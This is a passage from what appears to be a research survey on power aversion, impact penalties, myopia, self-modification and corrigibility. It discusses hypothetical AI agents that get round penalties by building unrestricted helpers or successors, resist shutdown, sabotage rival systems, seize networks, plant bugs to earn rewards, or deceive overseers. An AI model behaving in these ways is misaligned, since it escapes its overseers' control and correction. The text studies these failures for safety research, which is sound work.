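The penalty may also measure power wrongly. One version of Turner's agent compares each action with doing nothing for a single step. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and the engineers will switch it off unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it at once seems to gain the agent very little. With the discount factor of 0.996 used in Turner and colleagues' tests, the penalty is 1, but it would be 250 if the agent compared disabling the switch with being off. Turner and colleagues fixed this by having the agent look several steps ahead, but an agent with the faulty measure would have had no reason to ask for that fix.

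The software AI could have a similar gap. Suppose its penalty doesn't cover power held by other programs, and it considers plan C, which is worth 20 and involves building a helper with 3 units of power. The AI scores this plan at 20, so it prefers it to plan B, which scores 8. If the AI counted the helper's power, it would score plan C at 20 − 18 = 2 and choose plan B. By its present standard, learning to count helpers would therefore make it worse off by 12. It has even less reason to accept this correction than the correction to its penalty, which made it worse off by only 1.

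Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, found a loophole of this kind in impact penalties, including Turner's. In his example, a robot gets a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. Its penalty depends on any change in how soon it could reach a red button. It finds the parts of a second robot nearby, assembles them, and programs the second robot with two instructions:

- If the first robot heads for the red button, help or hinder it just enough that its prospects stay the same as before.
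- Otherwise, carry out whatever plan the first robot chose.

The first robot incurs no penalty for building the second, because doing so leaves its own ability to reach the red button unchanged. It then does nothing forever, which also incurs no penalty, while the second robot acts without restriction.

This works if the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Designers could instead compare the world with one in which the first robot had never acted. The second robot then faces some restrictions, but it may still be able to do things that the first can't. In another of Armstrong's examples, the first robot starts 8 moves from the red button and incurs a penalty if it gets any closer, so it has to take a corridor 28 moves long to reach the blue button. A second robot can walk straight past the red button and arrive in 9 moves. The first robot saves time if it can build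 the second in fewer than 19 moves.

The first robot must give up some control over the second for this to work. If it could order the second robot to turn towards the red button, the second robot's position would count as part of its own power. The penalty therefore encourages it to make its helper independent, which is the opposite of what its designers would want.

In Armstrong's most extreme case, the original agent sits in a box inside a new agent, which has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. The new agent is much like a successor, since it is in effect the original with fewer restrictions. An AI with this sort of penalty could therefore build a successor that lacks its power aversion, without changing its own goal.

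The argument is strongest in simple worlds. Armstrong acknowledges that an agent with many auxiliary goals would have to satisfy many constraints at once. He thinks an intelligent helper could manage this, and the helper would only have to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it. One reader suggested that the agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals might depend mostly on which helpers it could build. If the agent used up its resources on one powerful, general helper, that ability could fall, and the penalty would then discourage building one.

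Designers might try to count the power of everything the agent builds as part of the agent's own power. Armstrong points out that this is hard to define. For example, the agent could send a boulder rolling past the red button, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn. Designers could avoid having to identify the agent's helpers by counting the power of everyone and everything.

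### Disliking anyone's power

An AI that dislikes anyone holding great power has a reason to care about its successors, whether or not it regards them as itself. It would score plan C at 2, because the helper's 3 units count in full. It would also want to remove lapses from other AIs.

But it would also be averse to people gaining power. Suppose the AI subtracts 6 from an outcome's score for each unit of power that anyone gains, and a rival company is about to gain 4 units. The AI can prevent this by taking 2 units of control over the rival's network. That would subtract 12, whereas letting the rival gain power would subtract 24, so the AI has a reason to take power despite its aversion to it.

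It might also restrain others before giving up its own power. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, suggests that an AI that believes it is wrong to create new people might switch itself off only after sabotaging the development of any other capable system. A power-averse AI of this kind could have a similar reason to prevent anyone from replacing it with a less averse one.

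A very capable AI that obeys its overseers also gives them great power. It could reduce that power by becoming less useful or less obedient, so of the four forms, this one conflicts most directly with corrigibility. The AI would also preserve a wrong idea of how much power is too much. If the engineers wanted it to worry about people who might take over a country, but it worries about anyone who runs a large company, it will see its interference with companies as a success.

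### Inaction and shutdown

An agent that keeps reducing its power might end up doing nothing. In the grid-world tests by Turner and colleagues, doing nothing never brought a penalty. Finishing the task earned a reward of 1 but was penalized because it ended the episode, and the agent could then no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. With the scaling they used, finishing was worth 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty weight, so agents with λ above 1 never finished.

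They suggest that designers could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does useful work. This also seems sensible because an agent with too large a penalty is probably easier to correct than one with too small a penalty. It may not want the designers to lower the penalty, but obstructing them would usually mean gaining power, which it avoids even more strongly than the designers intended.

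Under a simpler penalty, the agent might prefer to switch itself off. Suppose the software AI expects its remaining tasks to be worth 9, but also expects that lapses it can't find will eventually bring it 2 units of power, for a penalty of 12. Carrying on is then worth −3, while being switched off is worth 0. Turner's formula discourages the agent from switching itself off, because that would greatly change its abilities, but still leaves it free to sit idle.

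D'Alessandro discusses a similar tendency in moral rules. If the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for doing good, the safest course is often to do as little as possible. Absolute bans make this worse, because nearly every act has some chance of breaking them. Designers could permit acts with a low enough chance of breaking the ban, but any threshold would be arbitrary. The threshold also wouldn't determine which of two forbidden acts the agent should choose when it had no permitted option.

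Developers are unlikely to keep an AI that won't work. D'Alessandro suggests that if earlier systems shut themselves down, developers might make the next one unable to do so. That system might then take whichever remaining option it considered best. If it wanted to limit everyone's power, that option could be to restrain people.

### Rules about the agent's own acts

Suppose the software AI has a rule against keeping access that its task doesn't need, instead of a penalty on power. If the rule covers only what the AI does now, the AI can write a successor that keeps every password it finds, as long as the AI itself keeps none. Carlsmith describes constraints of this kind, giving the example of an agent with a rule against lying that might refuse to lie now even if it could predict that refusing would lead it to tell five lies later. An agent bound in this way has no more reason than a perfectly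 myopic agent to care what its successor does.

Philosophers call a constraint agent-relative if it concerns what each agent does rather than how much of the forbidden thing happens in the world. An agent-relative rule against killing forbids you to kill one person even to prevent five killings by others. D'Alessandro notes that philosophers often take such rules to cover an agent's own future acts as well. On that reading, the agent must ensure that it never kills, which may require it to take precautions now.

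Some philosophers go further and argue that a person should break a rule once if this is necessary to avoid breaking it more often later. An AI that accepted this view would have a strong reason to repair its lapses, but it would also keep one password today if doing so would stop it from keeping five next month. In D'Alessandro's example, an AI that objects to creating people might disable or kill the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now because it expects its users to make it help create 10²³ more. Similarly, an AI with a rule against taking power might seize the training system because it expected its engineers to make a later version take much more power.

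The argument also assumes that the successor's acts are the AI's own. D'Alessandro thinks this is easiest to accept when a small modification leaves most of the AI's memory and beliefs intact. If he expected brain surgery to turn him into a murderous sadist otherwise much like himself, he would feel responsible for preventing that person's crimes. Copies are a harder case, because philosophers disagree about whether a person who splits in two survives as both. An AI might also feel responsible for a successor as a parent does for a child, without regarding the successor as itself. Parenthood seems the best comparison for a successor that the software AI helps train from scratch.

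Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, argues that such constraints rest on what agents are accountable for rather than on a special value each agent places on its own conduct. If he is right, the software AI should ask how far it is accountable for its successor. It might accept responsibility for the training examples it wrote but not for a flaw that came from the engineers' data.

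In a forum discussion of this problem, one participant said they would clearly pass on to a successor every such norm they endorse on reflection, and expected an AI that really valued integrity to try to do the same. The other agreed that such an AI would pass on its constraints, but thought that valuing integrity was an extra assumption. That seems right, because someone who values integrity usually wants more than to avoid certain acts, whereas a bare rule against keeping passwords implies nothing about what else the AI wants.

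Designers could add a rule against the AI building any agent that lacks the same rules. This is still a rule about the AI's present acts, so it doesn't require the AI to minimise future violations. But the AI would also pass on the gaps in its rules. If they cover passwords and money but not influence over people, the successor's rules will have the same gap.

### Satisficers

Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes another limit that an agent may have no reason to keep. A satisficer looks for a good enough result, such as an expected nine paperclips, while a maximiser always chooses the option with the highest expected value. Satisficers seem safer because making nine paperclips doesn't require taking over the world.

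Armstrong argues that if a satisficer's task is complicated and modifying itself is simple, its easiest plan for completing the task may be to become a maximiser. The expected value of U, the quantity it cares about, would be at least as high with a maximiser of U as with a satisficer, because a satisficer sometimes passes up the better option.

A commenter gave the example of Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips who appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down to get 10. Sally knows that she will accept the 9, because it meets her target, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally can meet her target only by turning herself into a maximiser before the toss.

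Other commenters pointed out that a satisficer already sure of meeting its target has no reason to change. That is true, but it may also have no reason to refuse a change. One commenter objected that Armstrong had left the limit out of what the agent wants. If Sally valued paperclips only up to nine, both strategies would be worth 8.5 to her and she would gain nothing by changing. If she valued only having an expected number between 8 and 11, she would refuse to become an agent that made as many as possible. Armstrong replied that these agents are maximisers with bounded goals, and that the remaining dispute was about words.

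Power aversion could be a rule about present acts or a penalty within the AI's values. A rule is like Sally's habit of accepting whatever meets her target. The software AI wants its tasks done well, and the rule limits only how it may do them now. When it designs a successor, it has a reason to leave the rule out if the successor would then do more work. A penalty is part of what the AI values, so the AI has a reason to preserve it, provided the penalty also applies to the successor's power.

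### How exact the aversion has to be

An aversion that never improves might still be good enough. Carlsmith accepts that an AI with great freedom to pursue long-term goals would need almost exactly the right ones, because powerful optimisation finds the cases in which a slightly wrong goal differs from the right one. He thinks refusing to seize power is less demanding. He compares it to recognising pictures of cats, which an AI can do reliably with a somewhat odd concept of a cat, whereas producing the most catlike image possible would require a much more accurate concept. Similarly, an honest person usually rules out dishonest acts and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest act.

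Carlsmith imagines two AIs, one that cares about honesty and one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. If honesty keeps the first AI from seizing power, schmonesty may do the same for the second. The two concepts need to match only on the dangerous opportunities the AIs actually encounter, just as two people can both be trustworthy while disagreeing about strange hypothetical cases of lying.

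For example, the software AI, with its penalty of 6, would disagree with an AI that had the intended penalty of 10 only about plans that offer between 6 and 10 in extra value for each extra unit of power. Suppose the software AI could seize the company's whole network, gaining 50 units of power and 200 in task value. It would score this plan at 200 − 300 = −100 and refuse, and an AI with the intended penalty would also refuse. But if the network were worth 400, the software AI would score the plan at 100 and go ahead, while the intended penalty would give −100. The error is harmless as long as the software AI never gets an opportunity that valuable.

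A gap in what the AI counts as its own power is more dangerous. If its helpers' power doesn't count, its power aversion gives it no more reason to avoid a helper with 3,000 units of power than one with 3. Carlsmith calls this kind of problem "nearest unblocked neighbor", where an AI that can't take one route to power may find a similar route that its constraint doesn't cover. He expects this to be worst when the AI has a great many routes available, so he wants developers to restrict its opportunities as well as shape its motives.

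He also thinks the constraint should have a finite weight. If it is too weak, the AI will override it when enough is at stake, and if it is too strong, the AI will be too cautious to be useful. The constraint might also stop working properly if the AI began to understand the world differently. For example, an AI that learned to think of itself as part of a larger system might no longer regard that system's passwords as something it had taken.

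Carlsmith's argument therefore supports tolerating some errors in an aversion, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to correct them. In the case of the two AIs, he assumes that designers have already solved several problems for the honest one, including stopping it from building subagents that lie on its behalf. He also says he would welcome a rigorous argument about how fragile corrigibility is, because he hasn't seen one showing that slightly different motives would probably lead to catastrophe.

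He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange motives. His hopes rest mainly on AIs of intermediate ability. Where possible, he wants developers to make an AI more capable only in settings where it has no opportunity to seize power, and then to test it before giving it riskier work. People would look for faults in the AI's aversion after each increase in ability, so they wouldn't have to depend on the AI wanting to correct those faults.

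## Whether small errors grow when an agent can modify itself

An agent that wants to preserve its goals can still lose them if it is a little careless in choosing its successors. Everitt and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to modify itself. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak analyze imperfect agents mathematically and find that one kind of small error can grow until the agent has completely lost its original goals, and that it can grow faster in more myopic agents.

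### The perfectly rational agent

In Everitt and colleagues' model, at each step an agent acts on the world and chooses the policy (a complete set of rules for acting) that it will follow at the next step. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts future utility by a factor of γ per step, so the whole future is worth at most 1/(1 − γ).

They consider an AI that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it replace its own utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. What the AI does depends on how it evaluates the change:

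- A "hedonistic" agent scores the future with the utility function it will have then. It makes the change, because every future then gets the top score.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but predicts the future as if its current policy would continue. It sees no difference between changing and not changing, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent uses its current utility function and takes into account that the new policy will choose its later actions. It sees that it would stop trying to win at chess, so it leaves the function alone.

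If a realistic agent chooses optimally at the start, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. If the next policy would do worse than the present one after something the agent might observe, adopting it would have a lower value now, so an optimal agent won't adopt it. The policy it does adopt is therefore as good as the first, and the same reasoning applies to each later change. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting itself to compute faster.

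An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), reached a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it. It concluded that such an agent won't change its discount factor either.

The proof requires a discount factor above 0. At γ = 0, the agent values only the current step, so even a perfect reasoner might adopt a worse policy for the next one. The absolutely myopic agent was willing to accept any successor for the same reason.

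### Four slightly imperfect agents

Tětek and colleagues keep this model but let the agent be slightly wrong in one of four ways. They measure the loss from step t onwards as valued at step t, without discounting it back to the start.

| What is slightly wrong | Meaning of the error | Worst-case loss from step t onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | The first choice, including the choice of successor, is worth up to ε less than the best one | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) |
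| Utility | The utility of each step is off by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) |
| Beliefs | The probabilities for the next observation are off by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) |
| Discounting | The agent uses γ where the correct factor is a higher γ* | γ*/(1 − γ*) − γ/(1 − γ), if γ is 0.5 or less |

The general formula for discounting reduces to this one for strongly myopic agents. Only the first formula contains t, so only errors of choice can become more harmful as time passes.

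An agent with a slightly wrong utility function may overrate a worse option by ε and underrate a better one by ε. It can then lose 2ε at every step, which adds up to 2ε/(1 − γ) with a discount factor of γ. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10. The agent makes the same mistake at step 1,000 as at step 1 because its utility function hasn't changed.

A loss that doesn't grow can still be large. If an agent's probabilities for each next observation are off by 1%, its forecast for 100 steps ahead can be off by 63%. At γ = 0.99, the upper bound on the loss from such errors is 99.5 out of a possible 100, and Tětek and colleagues show that the loss can be at least half that bound.

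Wrong discounting can also cause large losses. An agent with a discount factor of 0.1 will take an extra ninth of a unit today over an extra unit at every later step. If its designers wanted a factor of 0.9, they lose 9 − 1/9, or about 8.9 out of 10. The theorem covers only agents that are more impatient than their designers intended, and the software AI is too patient. But Tětek and colleagues note that the same method works for such agents. For the software AI, it limits the loss on the current task to at most 1/9, and this loss doesn't grow either.

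### Why errors of choice can grow

Suppose an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 makes choices that are within 0.01 of the best. It is considering a successor. If it chooses this successor, the next 66 tasks, counting the present one, will go well, but no later task will get done. When the 67th task arrives, the loss will be 10, which is everything the AI could have achieved from then on. Discounted to the present, that loss is 0.9^66 × 10, or about 0.0096, which is less than 0.01, so the AI may choose this successor.

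In general, a loss of size D that begins at step t is discounted to γ^(t−1) × D at step 1. The agent may overlook the loss if this discounted value is at most ε, so D can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). D can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is the most the agent can lose.

The decline can also be gradual. If the AI does its current task perfectly, it can accept a successor whose choices fall short by 0.01/0.9, or about 0.0111. That successor can accept one whose choices fall short by about 0.0123, and so on. The shortfall grows only slightly at each step, but it can be ten times as large after 22 steps and a hundred times as large after 44. By contrast, if an agent can't modify itself and its choices are always within ε of the best, it loses at most ε at each step.

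An agent may also overlook a harm because it is improbable. Suppose the AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving a certain message after its first task, and that its successor would then never do anything useful again. The message would lead to a loss of 9, as valued today, so the expected loss is only 0.009. The bound on errors of choice therefore applies to the average over what the agent might observe. In an unlucky case, the loss can reach its maximum almost immediately.

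### How myopia speeds up the loss

The next table gives the worst cases for an error of 0.01.

| Discount factor | Most the agent can lose | Delay before errors of choice can cost that much | Loss from wrong utility | Loss from wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | about 916 steps | 2 | 99.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 66 steps | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 8 steps | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | about 2 steps | 0.02 | 0.002 |

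A more myopic agent suffers less from wrong beliefs because it depends less on forecasts of the distant future. But errors in choosing actions can make it lose its original aims sooner, because it discounts distant harms more steeply.

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the most an agent can lose depends on its discount factor. An error of 0.01 is 1/10,000 of that maximum at γ = 0.99 and 1/200 at γ = 0.5. A fairer comparison would let each agent's choices fall short by 1% of the most it can lose. The first three delays would then be about 458, 44 and 7 steps, so myopia still speeds up the loss.

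Greater accuracy delays the maximum loss surprisingly little, especially for a very myopic agent. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 delays it by about 229 steps at γ = 0.99, but by only about 3 steps at γ = 0.5.

Tětek and colleagues point out that this doesn't matter to people who really do care less about the future at the rate γ, because the loss comes so late that they never count it as more than ε. It does matter if designers chose the discount factor for another reason, such as that planning far ahead takes too much computation. This applies to designers who want a myopic AI, because they use a low discount factor to discourage long-term scheming but still want the software to work next month.

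The formula also doesn't limit what the later agent is like. An agent that is useless by the original standard may be idle, or it may be working on a long-term plan of its own. An AI with a low discount factor has little interest in such plans, but it also has little reason to check whether its successors have them.

### Which errors the agent would repair

An agent with the wrong utility function or the wrong discounting judges its choices by the wrong standard. It keeps that standard when it modifies itself, so the resulting loss stays within a fixed bound, but the agent also doesn't correct the error. A basin of attraction requires errors to be corrected, so showing that these errors don't grow isn't enough to establish one. Everitt and colleagues accept Soares and colleagues' argument that a realistic agent would also resist its designers' attempts to correct it.

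Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for its errors of choice, or lapses, and remove them. But Tětek and colleagues note that when an agent in their model thinks about its own error, the same error affects that thinking. So lapses are the kind of error an agent has the most reason to repair, but also the only kind of these that can grow without its noticing.

Some errors are false beliefs, such as the corrigible AI's belief that nobody minded about test files. The bound for these errors doesn't shrink over time, because the model fixes their size in advance. In practice, though, an agent has no reason to protect a false belief, and it can ask whether the belief is true. Christiano's proposal works partly by turning what would otherwise be a wrong standard into a false belief about the overseer.

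Whether small errors grow depends on how the AI learns. Everitt and colleagues warn that if an agent learns values through changes to its utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. If each answer from the engineers replaces the AI's goal, the AI will expect the next answer to make its successor worse by its current goal, so it will want to stop asking. If its goal is always to do what the engineers want, and their answers only tell it what that is, it doesn't have this reason to stop.

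### The assumptions behind the growth

The result for errors of choice is a worst case. Tětek and colleagues show that the loss can come close to the bound by constructing a series of policies, each of which adopts the next, that all act well until a particular step and badly ever after. A careless agent would be unlikely to make errors that fit together in this way. Tětek and colleagues also show that random errors in utility or beliefs cause significant losses. Random errors in utility, for instance, cause an average loss of at least a quarter of the worst-case amount. They prove nothing similar for errors of choice, and they think an analysis with random errors of varying size could give very different results. It is therefore unknown how fast a slightly careless agent would deteriorate.

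The model also leaves out people who could correct the agent. Suppose engineers inspect the AI every ten steps and can restore the original if something has gone wrong. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 can grow to only about 0.03 between inspections. At γ = 0.5, it can reach the maximum loss after eight steps, before the next inspection. Human correction would help both agents, but the more myopic one would need more frequent inspections. Tětek and colleagues regard their result as an argument for more research on corrigibility.

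*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes another way self-modification could make correction harder. An agent may improve its results by giving itself a much more flexible model of the world. But the more patterns a learner can represent, the more examples it generally needs to tell which one is right. If the agent keeps adding flexibility, a limited number of corrections may no longer teach it anything general. This kind of growth doesn't depend on discounting, so patience would not prevent it.

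Both formal papers assume that the agent's utility function is neutral about self-modification. Some of the agents in earlier sections don't fit this assumption. If an agent loses 0.02 at the current step whenever it adopts a new policy, and its choices are always within 0.01 of the best, it will adopt a new policy only if doing so brings a benefit of more than about 0.01. Like the penalty for building a patient successor, this penalty applies at the current step, so it could deter even a very myopic agent. Everitt and colleagues considered penalising self-modification but preferred to avoid it, because some changes are useful and it may be hard to write a utility function that permits only those.

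The theorem applies to a power-averse agent unless its aversion covers building the successor. If the agent is averse only to gaining power, it can adopt a successor that behaves well for 66 tasks and then starts collecting passwords. The penalty for collecting them comes late, so the agent discounts it like any other distant loss.

The model is unrealistic in other ways too. It lets the agent make any change at any time without using any resources. It also assumes exponential discounting, so it leaves out agents whose shifting preferences would make them want to bind their successors. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the results on goal preservation as conditional and limited to idealised agents. According to the survey, researchers still don't know how well goal-preservation requirements hold when systems based on language models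 revise and reuse their own methods of improvement over long periods.

### Whether a prudent agent would decline risky changes

An agent that knew it might choose its successors badly could decide not to build any. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. He starts from the usual argument that people should fear AIs more capable than themselves, because those AIs may have different goals and nobody knows how to align them. He thinks an AI should fear a more capable successor for the same reason.

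Salib argues that an AI may have no advantage over people in aligning a successor, even though it could copy its own training objective, because that objective may not be what the AI values. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paperclips, and it learns to value bending metal into the right shape. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and learns to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but by the first AI's standard it is a dangerous failure. To make the successor value bending, the first AI would have to find that value among its own billions of parameters, which is as hard for it as for people.

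Salib then considers the order in which an AI might acquire three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor. He thinks recognising the risk is the easiest, since most people can understand it, and alignment the hardest. If so, AIs will recognise the danger before they can solve alignment, and progress will level off at about human ability for as long as the AIs can influence it. If alignment is easier than self-improvement, people will probably solve it soon as well.

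In an earlier economic model, from Joshua Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an AI also limits its own improvement. Gans assumed that an AI could improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals, but Salib's argument doesn't need that assumption.

There is little direct evidence on whether AIs would be this cautious. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch and then improve it, and the AI readily did both. But the new model was far less capable than the AI that trained it, so on Salib's account it posed no threat. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let language models edit their own instructions. Two Claude models chose to stop in every run, while GPT-4o did so in 11% of its runs.

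Even if Salib is right, prudence would only partly prevent errors from growing. It works best against dramatic changes, such as building a much more capable system. The gradual decline in the model doesn't require more capability, since each successor only has to be slightly more careless than the last. A prudent agent would also preserve any wrong standards it already has. The AI that values bending metal would refuse to build the successor its developers want, because that successor would care about paperclips.

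Prudence also requires an agent to care about what happens after the change. Suppose a successor would do slightly better on the current task but would work against the agent's aims from the fourth task onwards. At γ = 0.99, an agent with perfect judgement values the resulting loss at about 97, so no gain on a single task could persuade it to accept the successor. At γ = 0.1, the same loss is worth about 0.001, so the software AI would accept the successor for a gain of 0.002 on the current task, even though it would fully understand Salib's argument.

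Salib suggests that AIs might also try to stop people from building better systems, by spoiling their data or adding bugs to their code. They would have an extra motive, since developers usually stop running old models once they have better ones. A very myopic AI's lack of prudence would be an advantage here, because the AI would have little reason to interfere unless it benefited at once.

A power-averse agent could be cautious about creating successors without being much tempted to sabotage, because sabotage usually requires power. If it counts its successor's power as its own, it has a reason to decline a more capable successor even when it is certain that the successor shares its goals. But this caution also depends on the agent's discount factor. A power-averse agent that is very myopic will hardly mind a successor that waits a few tasks before seizing control.

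## Joining myopia or power aversion to corrigibility

Most myopic and power-averse agents have no reason to correct their own standard if it is wrong, but some will let their engineers correct it. Designers can rely on the engineers' corrections, or they can try to combine myopia or power aversion with a corrigible agent's motive to help.

### Not resisting correction and helping with it

A myopic AI may be easy to correct simply because it doesn't think about the things that would make it resist. According to *Some subtypes of taskishness / corrigibility*, a forum post from June 2026, an AI limited in this way can meet three of Soares and colleagues' requirements for an AI with a shutdown button. It shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't stop anyone from pressing it, and doesn't press it itself.

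The limits don't ensure that the AI's successors will also obey the button. The post compares a successor that makes 10 paperclips a day forever with one that makes 10 today and then shuts down. An AI that thinks only about today values them equally and might choose the first because its program is simpler. Over a series of successors, this indifference can therefore lead to designs that never stop, if those are also the simplest.

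The post contrasts this with "deep corrigibility", in which an AI acts as if it were incomplete and needed correction. If such an AI finds code that would make it fill the universe with paperclips, it removes the code or shuts itself down. It does the same with code that would make it create a utopia, because nobody asked for one and the AI might be mistaken. People usually have this kind of AI in mind when they describe corrigibility as a basin.

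Suppose the software AI is perfectly myopic and has noticed that it builds tools nobody needs. It will let the engineers retrain it but won't tell them about the tools, so they have to find the fault, work out its cause, decide how the next version should behave and check the result. They also have to protect the training system, because an AI that doesn't care about its future goals won't object if an intruder changes them.

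The engineers could reward the AI for reporting faults. If they add 0.2 to its reward for each fault they confirm, it will report any fault that takes less than 0.2 of effort to write up. But it will be trying to get confirmations, so it may report harmless quirks that are easy to demonstrate and leave out a serious fault that the engineers would find hard to believe. It could even add a bug to its own work and report it a minute later. A perfectly myopic AI at least has no reason to plant a bug today and report it tomorrow. An AI with a discount factor of 0.1 would do so if planting the bug took less than 0.02 of effort.

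### Serving what the overseer wants now

Act-based agents, which serve the overseer's short-term preferences, have a better reason to report their faults. Christiano describes one version, the approval-directed agent, which chooses actions by predicting how happy each would make the overseer.

"Short-term" describes when the results arrive, and the overseer may think about them for as long as she likes. A comment titled *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* uses the chess program AlphaZero as an example. Its long-term preference is to win the game. Its short-term preference is the move its neural network suggests at first, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose after a very long search. That search looks many moves ahead, so an action can satisfy a short-term preference and still be part of a long plan.

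Suppose the software AI works this way and notices the unneeded tools. The engineer would be glad to hear about them now, so it tells her. She would also approve of training examples that remove the habit from the next version, so it writes some. The motive for repair is her concern for next year's software. The AI needs to care only about her approval today, and this short horizon keeps other motives from competing with hers. If the AI wanted as much approval as possible over the coming year, it might hide the fault to keep her trust, or gradually persuade her that the tools were useful.

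The AI could also help her become a better overseer. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* suggests that it could advise her on how to define a better overseer, or could itself oversee a more powerful successor.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, explains why the timing of the overseer's judgement matters. (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's method for building such agents, which Byrnes doesn't expect to work well.) An AI that tries to get a high rating from its overseer may deceive or brainwash her. But if the AI chooses plans using her current judgement, a plan to brainwash her scores badly, even if she would be pleased afterwards.

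Byrnes thinks human pride can work like this. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and wants his approval. But Alex doesn't try to trick Hugh into thinking Alex is honest, because as soon as Alex considers it, he imagines Hugh being appalled.

An AI would also have to rely on an imagined overseer most of the time. Byrnes notes that a person considers several plans a second, so a useful amount of AI work would probably involve billions or trillions of judgements. No real overseer could make that many, and the AI's learned model of her may be wrong. The AI may also be unable to use that model to judge a plan for, say, new nanotechnology if she doesn't understand its concepts.

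An error in this model could disable the repair mechanism. One commenter asked what would correct imagined approval if it diverged from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that he had no plan for aligning AI and was only trying to understand the mechanism. He added that people sometimes act on their self-image even when they expect those they care about most to despise them for it. This can be admirable in a person, but an AI that followed an imagined engineer's wishes over the real engineer's would no longer be correctable.

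The LessWrong reference entry on corrigibility gives an extreme example of an AI that learns from people without letting them correct it. The AI's goal is to make people happy, and it has narrowed its theories of what makes them happiest to two drugs, an opiate and a stimulant. When people resist the opiate, it switches to the stimulant, but it still resists being turned off. An act-based AI therefore needs to let the engineer's answers change how it models her, as well as which existing theory it favors.

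In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), Hubinger asked how anyone could verify that an AI has this disposition. Verifying it through behaviour alone would require testing every possible input, so he wanted a description precise enough to check by looking inside the model. He suggested that the AI would need a pointer to what the human wants and a built-in incentive to improve that pointer, but he wasn't satisfied with any existing definition.

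Hubinger also gave a case in which myopia makes this kind of AI more useful. Suppose a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model. If it is optimizing to make its later predictions easy, it can give her blank answers, because it then has to predict only her and not the effect of its own advice. A myopic model gives the answer closest to the one she would give. Hubinger warned that without some guarantee, a model might only pretend to be myopic.

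In the same discussion, Wei Dai doubted that serving short-term preferences would be enough. A person may fail to recognise a valuable resource, or may unknowingly lose control by listening to a persuasive argument. An AI could then fix every fault the person would identify but leave the most important one. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice collects doubts about whether act-based agents would differ from ordinary goal-directed ones, since choosing the action with the highest predicted approval still means maximising a score.

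An AI that models the engineer well enough may also repair its own myopia. Suppose it gives tomorrow's approval a weight of 0.1, the engineer wants the weight to be 0, and telling her about the error earns 1 unit of approval today. The AI will tell her unless it expects silence to bring more than 10 extra units tomorrow. The engineer is therefore most likely to hear about the error early, before the AI can gain much by hiding it.

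### Removing the reason to resist updates

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses myopia to make an AI accept updates even if its original goal is long-term. The method has four steps:

1. Make the goal myopic. For each action, the AI predicts the total value it would achieve by the original goal if it took that action and then did its best. It receives this prediction as an immediate reward and has a discount factor of 0. So far its behaviour stays the same, because an action that protects the original goal still gets a high prediction.
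2. Let the AI reject updates at no cost. Each action now has one version that rejects any update and another that accepts it. An AI that can simply refuse has no reason to spend effort on disabling the update system.
3. Score both versions by the value the AI would expect if it rejected updates. It then no longer matters to the AI which version it chooses.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, for the version that accepts updates.

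If Q(s, a, reject) is the predicted value of taking action a in situation s and rejecting updates, the new reward is

R(s, a, reject) = Q(s, a, reject)

R(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, reject) + δ.

Suppose the engineers are about to shut down the software AI. Under its original goal, continuing its work is worth 10 and being shut down is worth 0. Disabling the off-switch would reduce the value of its work by 2.

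| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Work and reject shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Work and accept shutdown | 0 | 11 |
| Disable the switch and reject shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Disable the switch and accept shutdown | 8 | 9 |

The AI now works and accepts shutdown. If disabling the switch didn't lower the score, the last option would also score 11, so Hudson advises designers to ensure that disrupting the update channel lowers the score.

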